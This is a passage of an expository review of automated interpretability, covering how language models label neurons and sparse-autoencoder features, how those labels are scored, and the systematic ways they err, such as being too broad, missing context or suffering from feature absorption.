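# Systematic blind spots of language models that explain neurons and features

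## How a language model labels a neuron or feature

In automated interpretability, one language model describes the inner workings of another. Researchers want to know what each of a model's internal units responds to, but there are far too many to inspect by hand, so since 2023 they have given much of the work to a second model. They show it snippets of text on which a unit is active, and it writes a short label, such as "Farming and agriculture". Other people then rely on these labels to find units of interest, audit a model or steer its behaviour.

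Many labels are wrong, and some of the errors are biased in the same direction across units. To understand why, we need to know what information the labeling model receives and how its labels are checked.

### Neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer also contains a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A neuron is one scalar component of that MLP, and its activation is its value on a given token.

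A neuron that fired only on the names of months would be easy to label. But *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire in unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition. A model can use more concepts than it has neurons, and any one text involves only a few of them, so the model can store each concept as a direction in its vector space (a weighted combination of many neurons) and let the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then takes part in many concepts.

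Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those directions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form. Take a vector x from some layer of the model. The encoder computes

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

where W is a matrix with many more rows than x has entries, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. Often σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one feature: multiply x by that feature's row of W, add its offset, and keep the result if it is positive. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Training penalises two things, a poor reconstruction and too many active features. A typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, of which fewer than 1% are active on a given input. A transcoder has the same two parts,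 but researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input.

Features are easier to label than neurons, but still not easy. Paulo and colleagues labelled both in Google's Gemma 2 9B and scored the labels on a test where guessing scores about 0.5. The median label scored 0.74 for features from a 131,000-feature autoencoder and 0.59 for neurons, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token.

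### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the method. The team had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), they ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts and kept, for each neuron, the 20 on which it fired most strongly, which they had found to be better evidence than random texts. GPT-4 wrote a label from these 20 texts. Another instance of GPT-4 then received the label without the activations and predicted, token by token, how strongly the neuron would fire. The label scored higher the more closely these predictions matched the actual activations.

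Over 1,000 neurons received labels that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht note that the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were even lower in deeper layers and in larger models, and GPT-4's labels were worse than human-written ones.

OpenAI listed the method's limits, and the list is still a fair guide to what goes wrong. The labels were short, but a neuron's behaviour may be too complicated for a short description, because it may cover many concepts or one that people have no word for. The labels also described only the text on which a neuron fired, not its effect on the model's output. A neuron that fires on full stops might serve to capitalise the next word or to count sentences, and its label would be the same in either case. Because the labels described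 correlations rather than mechanisms, even a high-scoring label could fail on unfamiliar text. The procedure also required a lot of computing power.

Later work kept the basic loop but made it cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

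### One feature, step by step

Paulo and colleagues, whose pipeline grew out of the EleutherAI work, illustrate it with a feature that has to do with returning or reversing.

Researchers first run the model over a corpus, here 10 million tokens of web text split into 256-token stretches, and record where each feature is active. One feature is at zero on nearly all of the text, including "kindergarten, first, second", but is active in snippets such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

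The researchers choose 40 of the active snippets, each 32 tokens long. The explainer, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, receives each snippet as running text with markers around the active tokens and a list of activation strengths underneath. Its instructions are to find what the examples have in common. Its label begins with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and goes on to mention a return, a reversal or a shift of position, state or context.

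In the last step, a scorer, also a language model, grades the label. It is given the label and new snippets, and has to pick out the snippets on which the feature fires. In the published illustration, the new snippets include "We needed to go back-to" and "The term 'regression' was", and the scorer answers yes to three snippets and no to two.

It is a decent label but slightly off. "Return" is a noun in one of the snippets the explainer saw ("and a return of responsibility"), and so is "regression". A reader who had only the label also wouldn't guess that the central idea is going back, not movement in general. A scorer comparing the label with snippets about frozen pizza would have no reason to notice either problem.

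### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Everything in that last step depends on what the scorer has to do, and three tasks are in common use.

Simulation is OpenAI's original. The scorer predicts an activation â for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations a, with the tokens of all test texts pooled together:

r = cov(a, â) / (sd(a) · sd(â))

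A perfect match gives a correlation of 1, and an unrelated prediction gives about 0. Correlation ignores scale, so a scorer that predicts every activation at half its true height still scores 1. The score depends on putting the peaks in the right places. The test texts are usually a mixture of top-activating and random ones, so a scorer can raise its score considerably just by telling the two kinds apart. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested a predictor on 400 of OpenAI's neurons, using only the average activation of each text and no information about individual tokens. This predictor scored 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which were made from the labels.

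Detection is a yes-or-no question about a whole snippet: does the feature fire anywhere in it? Scores usually take the form of balanced accuracy,

½ × (share of activating snippets accepted + share of non-activating snippets rejected)

so that guessing earns 0.5. Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 activating snippets, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 non-activating ones. Some researchers report the area under the ROC curve instead, which also stands at 0.5 for guessing. Detection rewards a label that identifies the right kind of context. It is forgiving about tokens, since the scorer never has to say where in the snippet the feature fires.

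In fuzzing, the scorer sees snippets with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The score is calculated with the same formula as for detection. A label that identifies the right tokens can score well even if it includes little about their context. The strictness of the test depends on where the wrongly marked snippets come from. EleutherAI's first version marked the wrong tokens in snippets on which the feature does fire, so knowing the topic didn't help the scorer. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* setting marks random tokens in snippets on which the feature is silent, so a scorer given only the topic can still get most answers right.

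The three scores for one label can differ widely. Paulo and colleagues report a Gemma feature that fires on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because Magento". Its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fits it, but 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because such verbs appear in nearly every English sentence. Another feature, which fires on parts of web addresses, had a label that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a web address but could not tell which part of it the feature fires on.

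Researchers have not settled which score to trust. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate labels, fuzzing scores correlated best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the sampled examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. They found detection the most stable score and fuzzing too unreliable to use alone, since fuzzing scores shifted even when the researchers only paraphrased a label. These results are in tension, possibly because the groups used different models, scorers and test sets.

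### The tools in 2026

Most people who use labels look them up on Neuronpedia instead of making them. Neuronpedia is an open-source platform where users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors, including by the meaning of the label. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons from ten models.

For a long time the platform's main labelling method was an adaptation of OpenAI's. In June 2025 its founder introduced another, described in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025). The new prompt also gives the explainer the output tokens that the feature promotes and the tokens that come directly after its strongest activation. The old method had labelled one feature "citation numbers", but the new method labelled it "say 8" because an 8 followed every time. For part of Gemma 2 2B, the new method's labels are now the default in attribution graphs,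 the diagrams that trace how units contributed to one output.

Researchers can label their own features with Delphi, a library that Paulo and colleagues released. According to PyPI's *Automated Interpretability* page, its standard run still follows their recipe, with 10 million tokens, Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer and detection as the score. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024 and is well behind the best models of 2026. It is doubtful that a better explainer would help much, though, because Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 70B and a human labeller had nearly the same detection and fuzzing scores.

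A newer approach labels features without using text snippets. Neuronpedia staff passed feature vectors directly to a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into plain English, and sometimes got labels that matched the texts that activate the feature most strongly. The staff have asked for volunteers to test this method properly.

### Where evidence drops out

If a capable model and a human do about equally well from the same evidence, the evidence may be limiting both. Some of it is lost in choosing the snippets, formatting the prompt, asking for a short answer and choosing the test examples.

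The explainer is given only a selection of text snippets for each feature, and the choice of corpus limits what those snippets can show. Of the 131,000 features per layer in one Gemma autoencoder, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired in their 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On a corpus closer to the training data, the figures were 1% and 15%. An explainer given 32-token snippets cannot detect a pattern that spans a page, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss such features. The language of the corpus may also matter. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) presents evidence that some features carry the same meaning across languages, but their labels fail when the content appears in Serbian. When an explainer is given only top-activating examples, its labels also fit weaker activations less well.

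The prompt format affects how the explainer reads the remaining text. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a column of tokens, each followed by its activation, which preserves every number but makes the text hard to read as running text. EleutherAI used running text with markers around the active tokens, and optionally left tokens below an activation threshold unmarked. Both formats draw attention to particular tokens, and the explainer has to infer from the unmarked words around them why those tokens matter. It is unclear how much harm this does. Adding or removing the activation strengths in Paulo and colleagues' prompt changed the median scores by only 0.01.

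Their prompt includes the instructions "Keep your interpretations short and concise" and "Do not make lists of possible interpretations", and it lets the explainer skip uninformative examples without comment. These instructions suit a feature with one meaning, but for a feature with two they come close to telling the explainer to drop one. Lin's method goes further and aims for a word or two. He concedes that it may do worse on subtle patterns over longer texts, though he had not yet found a case. The recent labels on Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page include two for the same feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, both displayed with a snippet about a study population "non-consecutively included". One explainer wrote "con" and the other "science/tech". A single word can describe the token or the setting, but hardly both. Kim and colleagues divide explainer failures in much the same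 way, into labels that miss a shared surface pattern and labels that miss a shared context.

Testing is the last chance to catch a bad label, but the test examples often come from the same narrow data as the examples used to write the label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, the explainer will probably label the feature "Tom", and the scorer will give that label a perfect score. Adding random snippets on which the feature doesn't fire seldom helps, because they are unlikely to contain "Tom".

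A carelessly built test can also give away its answers. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, where the activating snippets are 17 tokens long and nearly always have the strongest activation in the middle. Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. This doesn't prove that the models exploited the pattern, because Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the platform's code, and the models' answers rarely matched the rule's on the few items where the rule was wrong. It does mean that a high score on those items is weak evidence that the label is right.

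Delphi has a partial remedy, which is off by default. It searches for hard negatives, which are snippets that resemble the activating ones in meaning but don't activate the feature, and shows some of them to the explainer as well.

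## When a wrong label is a systematic error

Nobody can correct the labels of a million features one by one, so it matters whether the errors follow a pattern. A reader who knows that labels for a certain kind of feature tend to be too broad can read them more narrowly or look for better ones. If all they know is that a third of all labels are wrong, they can do little except distrust every label.

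A blind spot is a region or kind of unit behaviour on which labels err more than elsewhere, in the same direction, across repeated runs. If labels are equally bad everywhere, the problem is general. If half the errors make labels too broad and half make them too narrow, readers have no consistent bias to correct for. If the same explainer gets the label right on a second run, the first error was due to chance.

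*Tree SAE* (2026) uses "blind spots" in a different sense, for gaps in a feature, as when a feature for female names does not activate on "Lily". Such a gap also makes the label "female names" wrong, so it is easy to confuse with an explainer's blind spot. But the gap is a fault in the feature, and a better explainer would not remove it.

### All and only

To see which way a label errs, we need to know exactly what it commits us to. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read a label as the claim that a unit fires on all the inputs the label describes and on no others. Let E be the set of test inputs that fit the label, and A the set on which the unit's activation is above zero. The label is exactly right if E and A are the same set. It can fall short in two ways:

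precision = |E ∩ A| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ A| / |A|

The label "years between 2000 and 2003" has lower precision if the unit does not activate on "2001", and lower recall if the unit also activates on "pizza". Precision is low when a label is too broad, and recall is low when it is too narrow. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only when both are high.

Some researchers apply the terms "precision" and "recall" to the feature instead of the label. They would say that a "starts with S" feature that ignores the word "short" has imperfect recall, because it misses some words that start with S. In the terms above, the label "starts with S" has imperfect precision, and the fraction is the same.

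These measures are only as exact as the label's wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is a good medium for such labels and would prefer something closer to a programming language.

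### The audit of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues applied their definition to 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring labels. They drew these at random from the labels of about 1,700 neurons, 0.6% of the total, whose labels scored at least 0.8 in GPT-4's simulations.

For each neuron, they built two sets of test sentences. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and dropped the wrong and ambiguous ones.

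The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. When the team paired labels with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the labels did contain information about their neurons. But the average label missed half of the test inputs on which its neuron fired, even though these were supposed to be the best labels in the collection.

GPT-4's scores were no guide to which labels were better. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1. All the neurons in the sample had scores between 0.8 and 1, and so narrow a range would weaken any correlation, but the team also showed how a bad label can get a perfect score. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Its precision is 0.5 on a test that uses both years equally. OpenAI's test used ten texts, five top-activating and five random. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at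 least one of the random texts does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p at 0.1%, the test would expose the error about once in 200 attempts.

The audit established that the labels were often wrong, but it is harder to say whether they were wrong in a consistent way. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest, which suggests that errors concentrate in some kinds of label. When the team read through 100 labels with recall errors, they found at least six whose neurons also fired on antonyms. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to big ones. Another, labelled "days of the week", fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to fire on days that did not follow "on". In both cases GPT-4 had labelled the neuron with only part of a broader pattern. In most cases,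 though, the extra inputs had nothing to do with the label and formed a separate concept, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

A neuron might fire on exactly the inputs its label describes and still have no influence on what the model does with them. Huang and colleagues tested for this influence separately. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced a neuron's activation with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001. They built two such tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and replaced the activations of increasingly large groups of neurons.

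Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words did much better than either. So some neurons did matter, but the labels were a poor way to find them. This doesn't necessarily count against each label, however. The team found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer. If no single neuron carries a concept, any label for a single neuron will fail this test, however well it describes the inputs.

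The evidence so far concerns GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2, a small, old model. Feature labels may typically err in the opposite direction, by being too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes them as high in recall but low in precision. In an informal check, language models turned a subset of the paper's labels into search patterns, which were then compared with where the features fired. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Because these errors are all of the same kind, they are closer to a blind spot than anything in the GPT-2 audit.

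### Bad luck and noisy scores

The simplest way to rule out random error is to run the explainer again on the same evidence. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) did this by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol classify 91 features three times, using the same list of 20 tokens per feature and with no memory of earlier runs. All three runs agreed on 93.4% of the features. Free-form labels would probably vary more, because sorting features into categories is easier to repeat consistently than writing a label from scratch.

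An explainer with a strong bias will give the same wrong label every time, so its consistency does not show that the label is right. Agreement between different explainers has the same problem to a lesser degree. Kim and colleagues treat the consensus of three language models as a sign that a label is reliable, but acknowledge that it may reflect biases the models share.

Scores also vary by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a feature's detection score was much less consistent when they drew new activating examples than when they switched explainers. A single low score may therefore be due to chance, so it is worth rescoring the label on fresh examples before looking for a cause.

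### When the feature is at fault

A wrong label is a systematic error only if we can point to a better one. A label that is wrong on every run and every test may still be the best anyone could write if the unit follows no describable rule.

Sometimes it is easy to see that a feature is coherent and its label is wrong. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature labeled "belt" that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two more examples from Neuronpedia. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all, while texts written to fit a label about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. The other feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. All three wrong labels were too broad, though the examples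 are hand-picked and may not be typical.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets on which a feature fires, with the active tokens marked, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They ran the new texts through the original model. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activated it.

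Sensitivity can be read as an estimate of the precision of a label that describes the snippets perfectly and nothing else. If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.2, even a perfect explainer working from those snippets would write a label that is wrong about most of the inputs it covers.

The team sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 features that had at least 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of the snippets after these were cut to about 20 tokens. Most were highly sensitive. However, of the 1,347 with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. About 6% of the features that looked best by the usual standard therefore failed to activate on at least half of the texts that resembled their own examples.

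To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, the team had people compare new texts with a feature's activating snippets, without telling them where each text came from. The raters found 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the snippets, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. The study was small and at least one rater was an author, but the raters correctly rejected all 16 texts written for unrelated features.

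The figures might be too high, because the filter removed rare features and those that depend on longer contexts, and sensitivity may well be lower among them. The figures might also be too low. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero despite a high interpretability score, and Tian and colleagues suspect that three of them scored zero because the generated texts began with the word that was meant to activate the feature. A feature might also have low sensitivity without being defective if it follows a subtle rule that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the raters noticed.

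One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traces it to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low during training. It happens when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model represents the two concepts as perpendicular directions of length 1. An ideal autoencoder would have a feature for each. On the word "short", both would fire with strength 1, so a penalty on total activation would be 2. But the autoencoder can also learn a single feature that points along the sum of the two directions. This feature alone rebuilds the same vector by firing with strength √2, or about 1.41, which makes the penalty smaller. The "starts with S" feature then must not fire on "short", or its direction would be counted twice.

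An experiment with artificial data made from four known concepts demonstrated this. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one concept occurred only together with another, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present.

The same thing happens in real models. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature fires on "short" and its variants, and contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off this second feature made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from it. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published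 ones. In the autoencoder that Kim and colleagues examined, one feature similarly fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design that learns nested sets of features from general to specific, reduce the problem but don't remove it. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), their general features are less likely to stop firing entirely, but still tend to fire more weakly when a specific one fires strongly.

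If a feature fires on words starting with S but skips only "short", it is fair to call the label "starts with S" incomplete. "Starts with S, except 'short'" is accurate and brief, and an explainer could write it if it were shown the exception. But *SAEBench* (2025) describes features that fire on 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. A complete label for those would have to list the exceptions, so the fault clearly lies with the feature.

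Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. All three attributed most bad labels to bad features from the autoencoder. Each put between 7,123 and 7,613 features in the category of noisy activation, where the snippets had no coherent pattern, and between 801 and 1,430 in the two categories for patterns the explainers had missed.

These totals are rough because each researcher gave a final diagnosis by hand to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest with poor accuracy. The hand-made diagnoses show the same tendency, with two to four times as many noisy features as missed patterns. A bigger problem is the noisy category itself. Kim and colleagues concede that polysemantic features, and features best described by their effect on the output, may not belong in it. A feature with two clear meanings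 can look incoherent to someone searching for one.

### Explainer or evidence

An explainer may miss a better label because it tends to generalise too far, or because the snippets contained nothing to rule out the broader reading. Researchers can tell which by varying the explainer and the snippets separately. If several explainers get the same snippets and instructions and only some make the error, the error comes from those explainers. If one explainer gets different snippets for the same unit and the error disappears or changes direction, the error came from the snippets.

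When Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only a feature's top-activating examples, it tended to write labels too specific to cover the feature's other activations. When they gave it examples from the whole range of activation strengths, its labels were sometimes too broad to be meaningful. The explainer was the same in both cases, so a fixed tendency toward narrow or broad labels can't account for both errors.

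Clean comparisons between explainers are harder to find. Kim and colleagues used labels from three language models, but they took two of the sets from Neuronpedia, where the models had been given different snippets from the third, so disagreements between labels could be due to the model or the snippets. The similar scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 70B and a human labeller also don't show that they make similar errors, since two labellers can earn the same score with opposite errors.

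Another approach is to label features without snippets. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to label a feature of Llama 3.1 8B directly from its vector. Labels from a trained copy of the same model scored 0.45 on simulation, slightly above the 0.43 of the existing Neuronpedia labels. But Li and colleagues used Neuronpedia labels as the correct answers in training, so if those labels share a bias, the trained explainer has probably learned it.

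Sometimes the snippets and the explainer are both to blame for a wrong label. For the feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", the labels "Tom" and "Tom after Hello" fit the snippets equally well, and an explainer told to be brief will tend to choose the shorter one. We could separate the two causes by adding a snippet in which "Tom" appears without "Hello" and the feature doesn't fire. If the explainer then writes "Tom after Hello", it only lacked evidence, but if it still writes "Tom", the explainer itself has a problem.

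### People with the same snippets

Someone might object that language models have little to do with these errors. If people make the same mistakes when they see the same snippets, the method is at fault, and the phrase "blind spots of language models" is misleading.

The raters in the sensitivity study looked at a feature's snippets and then mistook most of the texts that failed to activate it for texts that did. A label based on their impression would have been too broad, much like a language model's. One researcher who worked with Kim and colleagues said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Another read the explainers' suggestion, "missing", before looking at the snippets, and rejected it after finding few matches. The researcher accepted it after looking more closely and noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted".

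*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, with features from a vision model. Most participants labeled two features "branches" and "water", and so did Google's Gemma, which worked from captions of the images. But these are easy concepts, and two features are too few to support conclusions about hard cases. OpenAI's original study provides some evidence on the other side, because people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. At least some of the errors in 2023 therefore came from the model.

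None of these studies compares the direction of people's errors with that of a model's errors on the same snippets, which would be needed to settle the matter. If the objection is right, the labels are still systematically wrong, but the remedy changes. A stronger explainer would help little, and a person who checks labels against the same snippets would tend to approve the mistakes. It would be more useful to type in a new sentence and see whether the feature fires, as one of Kim and colleagues' researchers asked to do.

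## Naming tokens instead of abstract meaning

Paulo and colleagues had their explainer label one feature twice, using two sets of snippets. Given the snippets with the strongest activations, it labeled the feature as firing on descriptions of food, often leftovers. Given snippets from across the whole range of activation strengths, it described tokens that "precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". The food label scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. The grammatical label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, little better than guessing.

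The grammatical label describes the words around which the feature fires and misses what the text is about. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, see a similar weakness in all labels written from text, because such labels describe what a feature's examples have in common, which may not be what the feature represents. It is harder to show that explainers systematically name tokens instead of meaning, because some features do respond to single words. Explainers also make the opposite mistake, reading a concept into a feature that only tracks a string of letters.

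### Measuring how token-bound a feature is

A feature is token-level if one or a few specific tokens determine whether it fires. An abstract feature depends on meaning, role or context, and can fire on many different tokens. For example, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that fires strongly on "regret", "grief" and "sorrow" and more weakly on "heart" and "ache".

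Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measure the difference by the entropy of a feature's activation over token identities. They take the top-activating examples that the explainer receives and add up the feature's activation on each distinct token. If p(t) is token t's share of the total, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

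Suppose a feature's activations add up to 24. If all 24 fall on "coffee", that token's share is 1, and H = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. If the 24 are spread evenly over eight tokens, such as "coffee", "espresso", "latte" and five others, each token has an activation of 3 and a share of 1/8, so

H = −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits

Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of tokens, which is 1 for the concentrated feature and 8 for the evenly spread one. Real features usually lie in between. If half the activation fell on "coffee" and the other seven tokens shared the rest equally, H would be about 2.4 bits, or 5.3 effective tokens.

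Entropy measures how many tokens a feature fires on, not whether they have anything in common. A feature that fires equally on "security" and "oz" has an entropy of 1 bit but is not abstract. Conversely, EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". This feature has zero entropy even though it depends on context. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not directly measure abstractness.

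Researchers at EleutherAI tested whether features depend on context. They selected features with no more than 20 distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations, put each of these tokens among 19 random ones, and checked whether the feature still fired. In a sample of 1,000 features from GPT-2, a substantial share of those in the early layers still fired, so the token alone was enough to activate them.

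Another option is to ask a language model to judge whether a feature represents a concept. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives the model ten typical strong activations of the feature. The feature counts as a concept only if one meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six of the ten, and no rule about surface form would be enough by itself. Surface form includes exact words, names, fixed phrases and local syntax. The rule is sensible, but the judge is the same kind of model as the explainer and may have the same blind spots.

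Depending on these distinctions, a token label can be too broad or too narrow. The label "stop" is too broad for the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", while "the word 'regret'" would be too narrow for the feature that fires on expressions of grief. A bias toward tokens therefore wouldn't consistently make labels too broad or too narrow. To detect it, researchers would have to check whether labels regularly leave out context or meaning.

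### What might push explainers toward tokens

The most obvious possible cause is the prompt. OpenAI's original format lists tokens and activations in a column, which breaks up the sentences. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) tested four alternatives that kept the text readable. One added a list of the most active tokens after each text, one put square brackets around those tokens, and two did both, one with activation values and one without. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then used each format to label neurons of GPT-2 XL.

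With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, all four alternatives beat OpenAI's original format. The best, the plain text followed by a list of tokens, had an average simulation score of 0.212, compared with 0.172 for the original. Five authors also rated the labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them, and their average rating rose from 3.49 to 4.31. With GPT-4, the simulation scores of all five formats were within 0.01 of one another, and the ratings did not differ significantly.

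The best format for GPT-3.5 included a bare list of tokens, which is some evidence against the theory that pointing at tokens makes labels worse. In the one example that Lee and colleagues show, all five labels identify the theme of retail and stores, and two add words such as "retailers" and "shops" as illustrations. But the study was not designed to measure a bias toward tokens. Labels score higher in simulation when they predict the right tokens, so a format could have scored higher because it tied labels more closely to specific tokens.

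In their prompt, Paulo and colleagues mark the active tokens and call them "special words", but they also instruct the explainer to summarise patterns instead of giving examples of important tokens. The resulting labels often name a kind of word. The paper shows the labels of eight features that fire on a single sentence. The researchers did not choose these features for their labels, yet all eight labels name a part of speech. One is "Adjectives describing a person's expertise or proficiency", which is informative. Another begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers nearly every noun in English. Eight labels is a small sample, but they are what we would expect from an explainer that generalises only from the marked words.

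If so, it might help to tell the explainer to look at the surrounding text. Paulo and colleagues tried a longer prompt that told the explainer to list the marked words, describe what the surrounding texts had in common, and then write a label. The median detection score was 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the standard prompt. In EleutherAI's earlier tests, this kind of step-by-step reasoning led the explainer to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. Both groups used Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and current models may benefit more from the instruction.

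Short snippets could cause the same problem by leaving out context. Suppose a feature fires on pronouns that refer to the defendant in a court report. If the defendant's name appeared 100 tokens earlier, a 32-token snippet would show only "he" or "she" in a passage about a trial, and "pronouns in legal text" would be a reasonable guess. Paulo and colleagues explain that longer snippets would have required showing fewer of them or using a much more powerful explainer.

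Varying the length slightly hardly changed the scores. Perhaps few features depend on distant context. But the tests probably wouldn't have detected it if many did, because most of the non-activating snippets were random and would seldom have contained the relevant token, as with "Tom" after "Hello".

A third possibility is that shared words are easier to spot than shared roles. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues examined a feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It fired mainly on words that came after "cup of" or "drank", even when the word was "poison", and it did not fire on "coffee" alone. The feature seems to track a position in the sentence that almost any noun could fill, but its label names the drinks that usually appear there.

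*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar feature, which appears to fire on verbs that take a body part as an argument, as "shrug" takes "shoulders". Its automated label may be partly inaccurate. These verbs have no word in common, so the explainer has to notice how they are used. A feature in an arithmetic circuit that fired on many different numbers would pose the same difficulty. However, one researcher who diagnosed features for Kim and colleagues had the impression that surface patterns are easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Nobody has compared how often explainers miss each kind.

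### Trained and random transformers

If explainers do worse on abstract features, labels should be better for a model whose features are nearly all token-level. Heap and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, although their aim was to test whether label scores could distinguish a trained model from one that had learned nothing.

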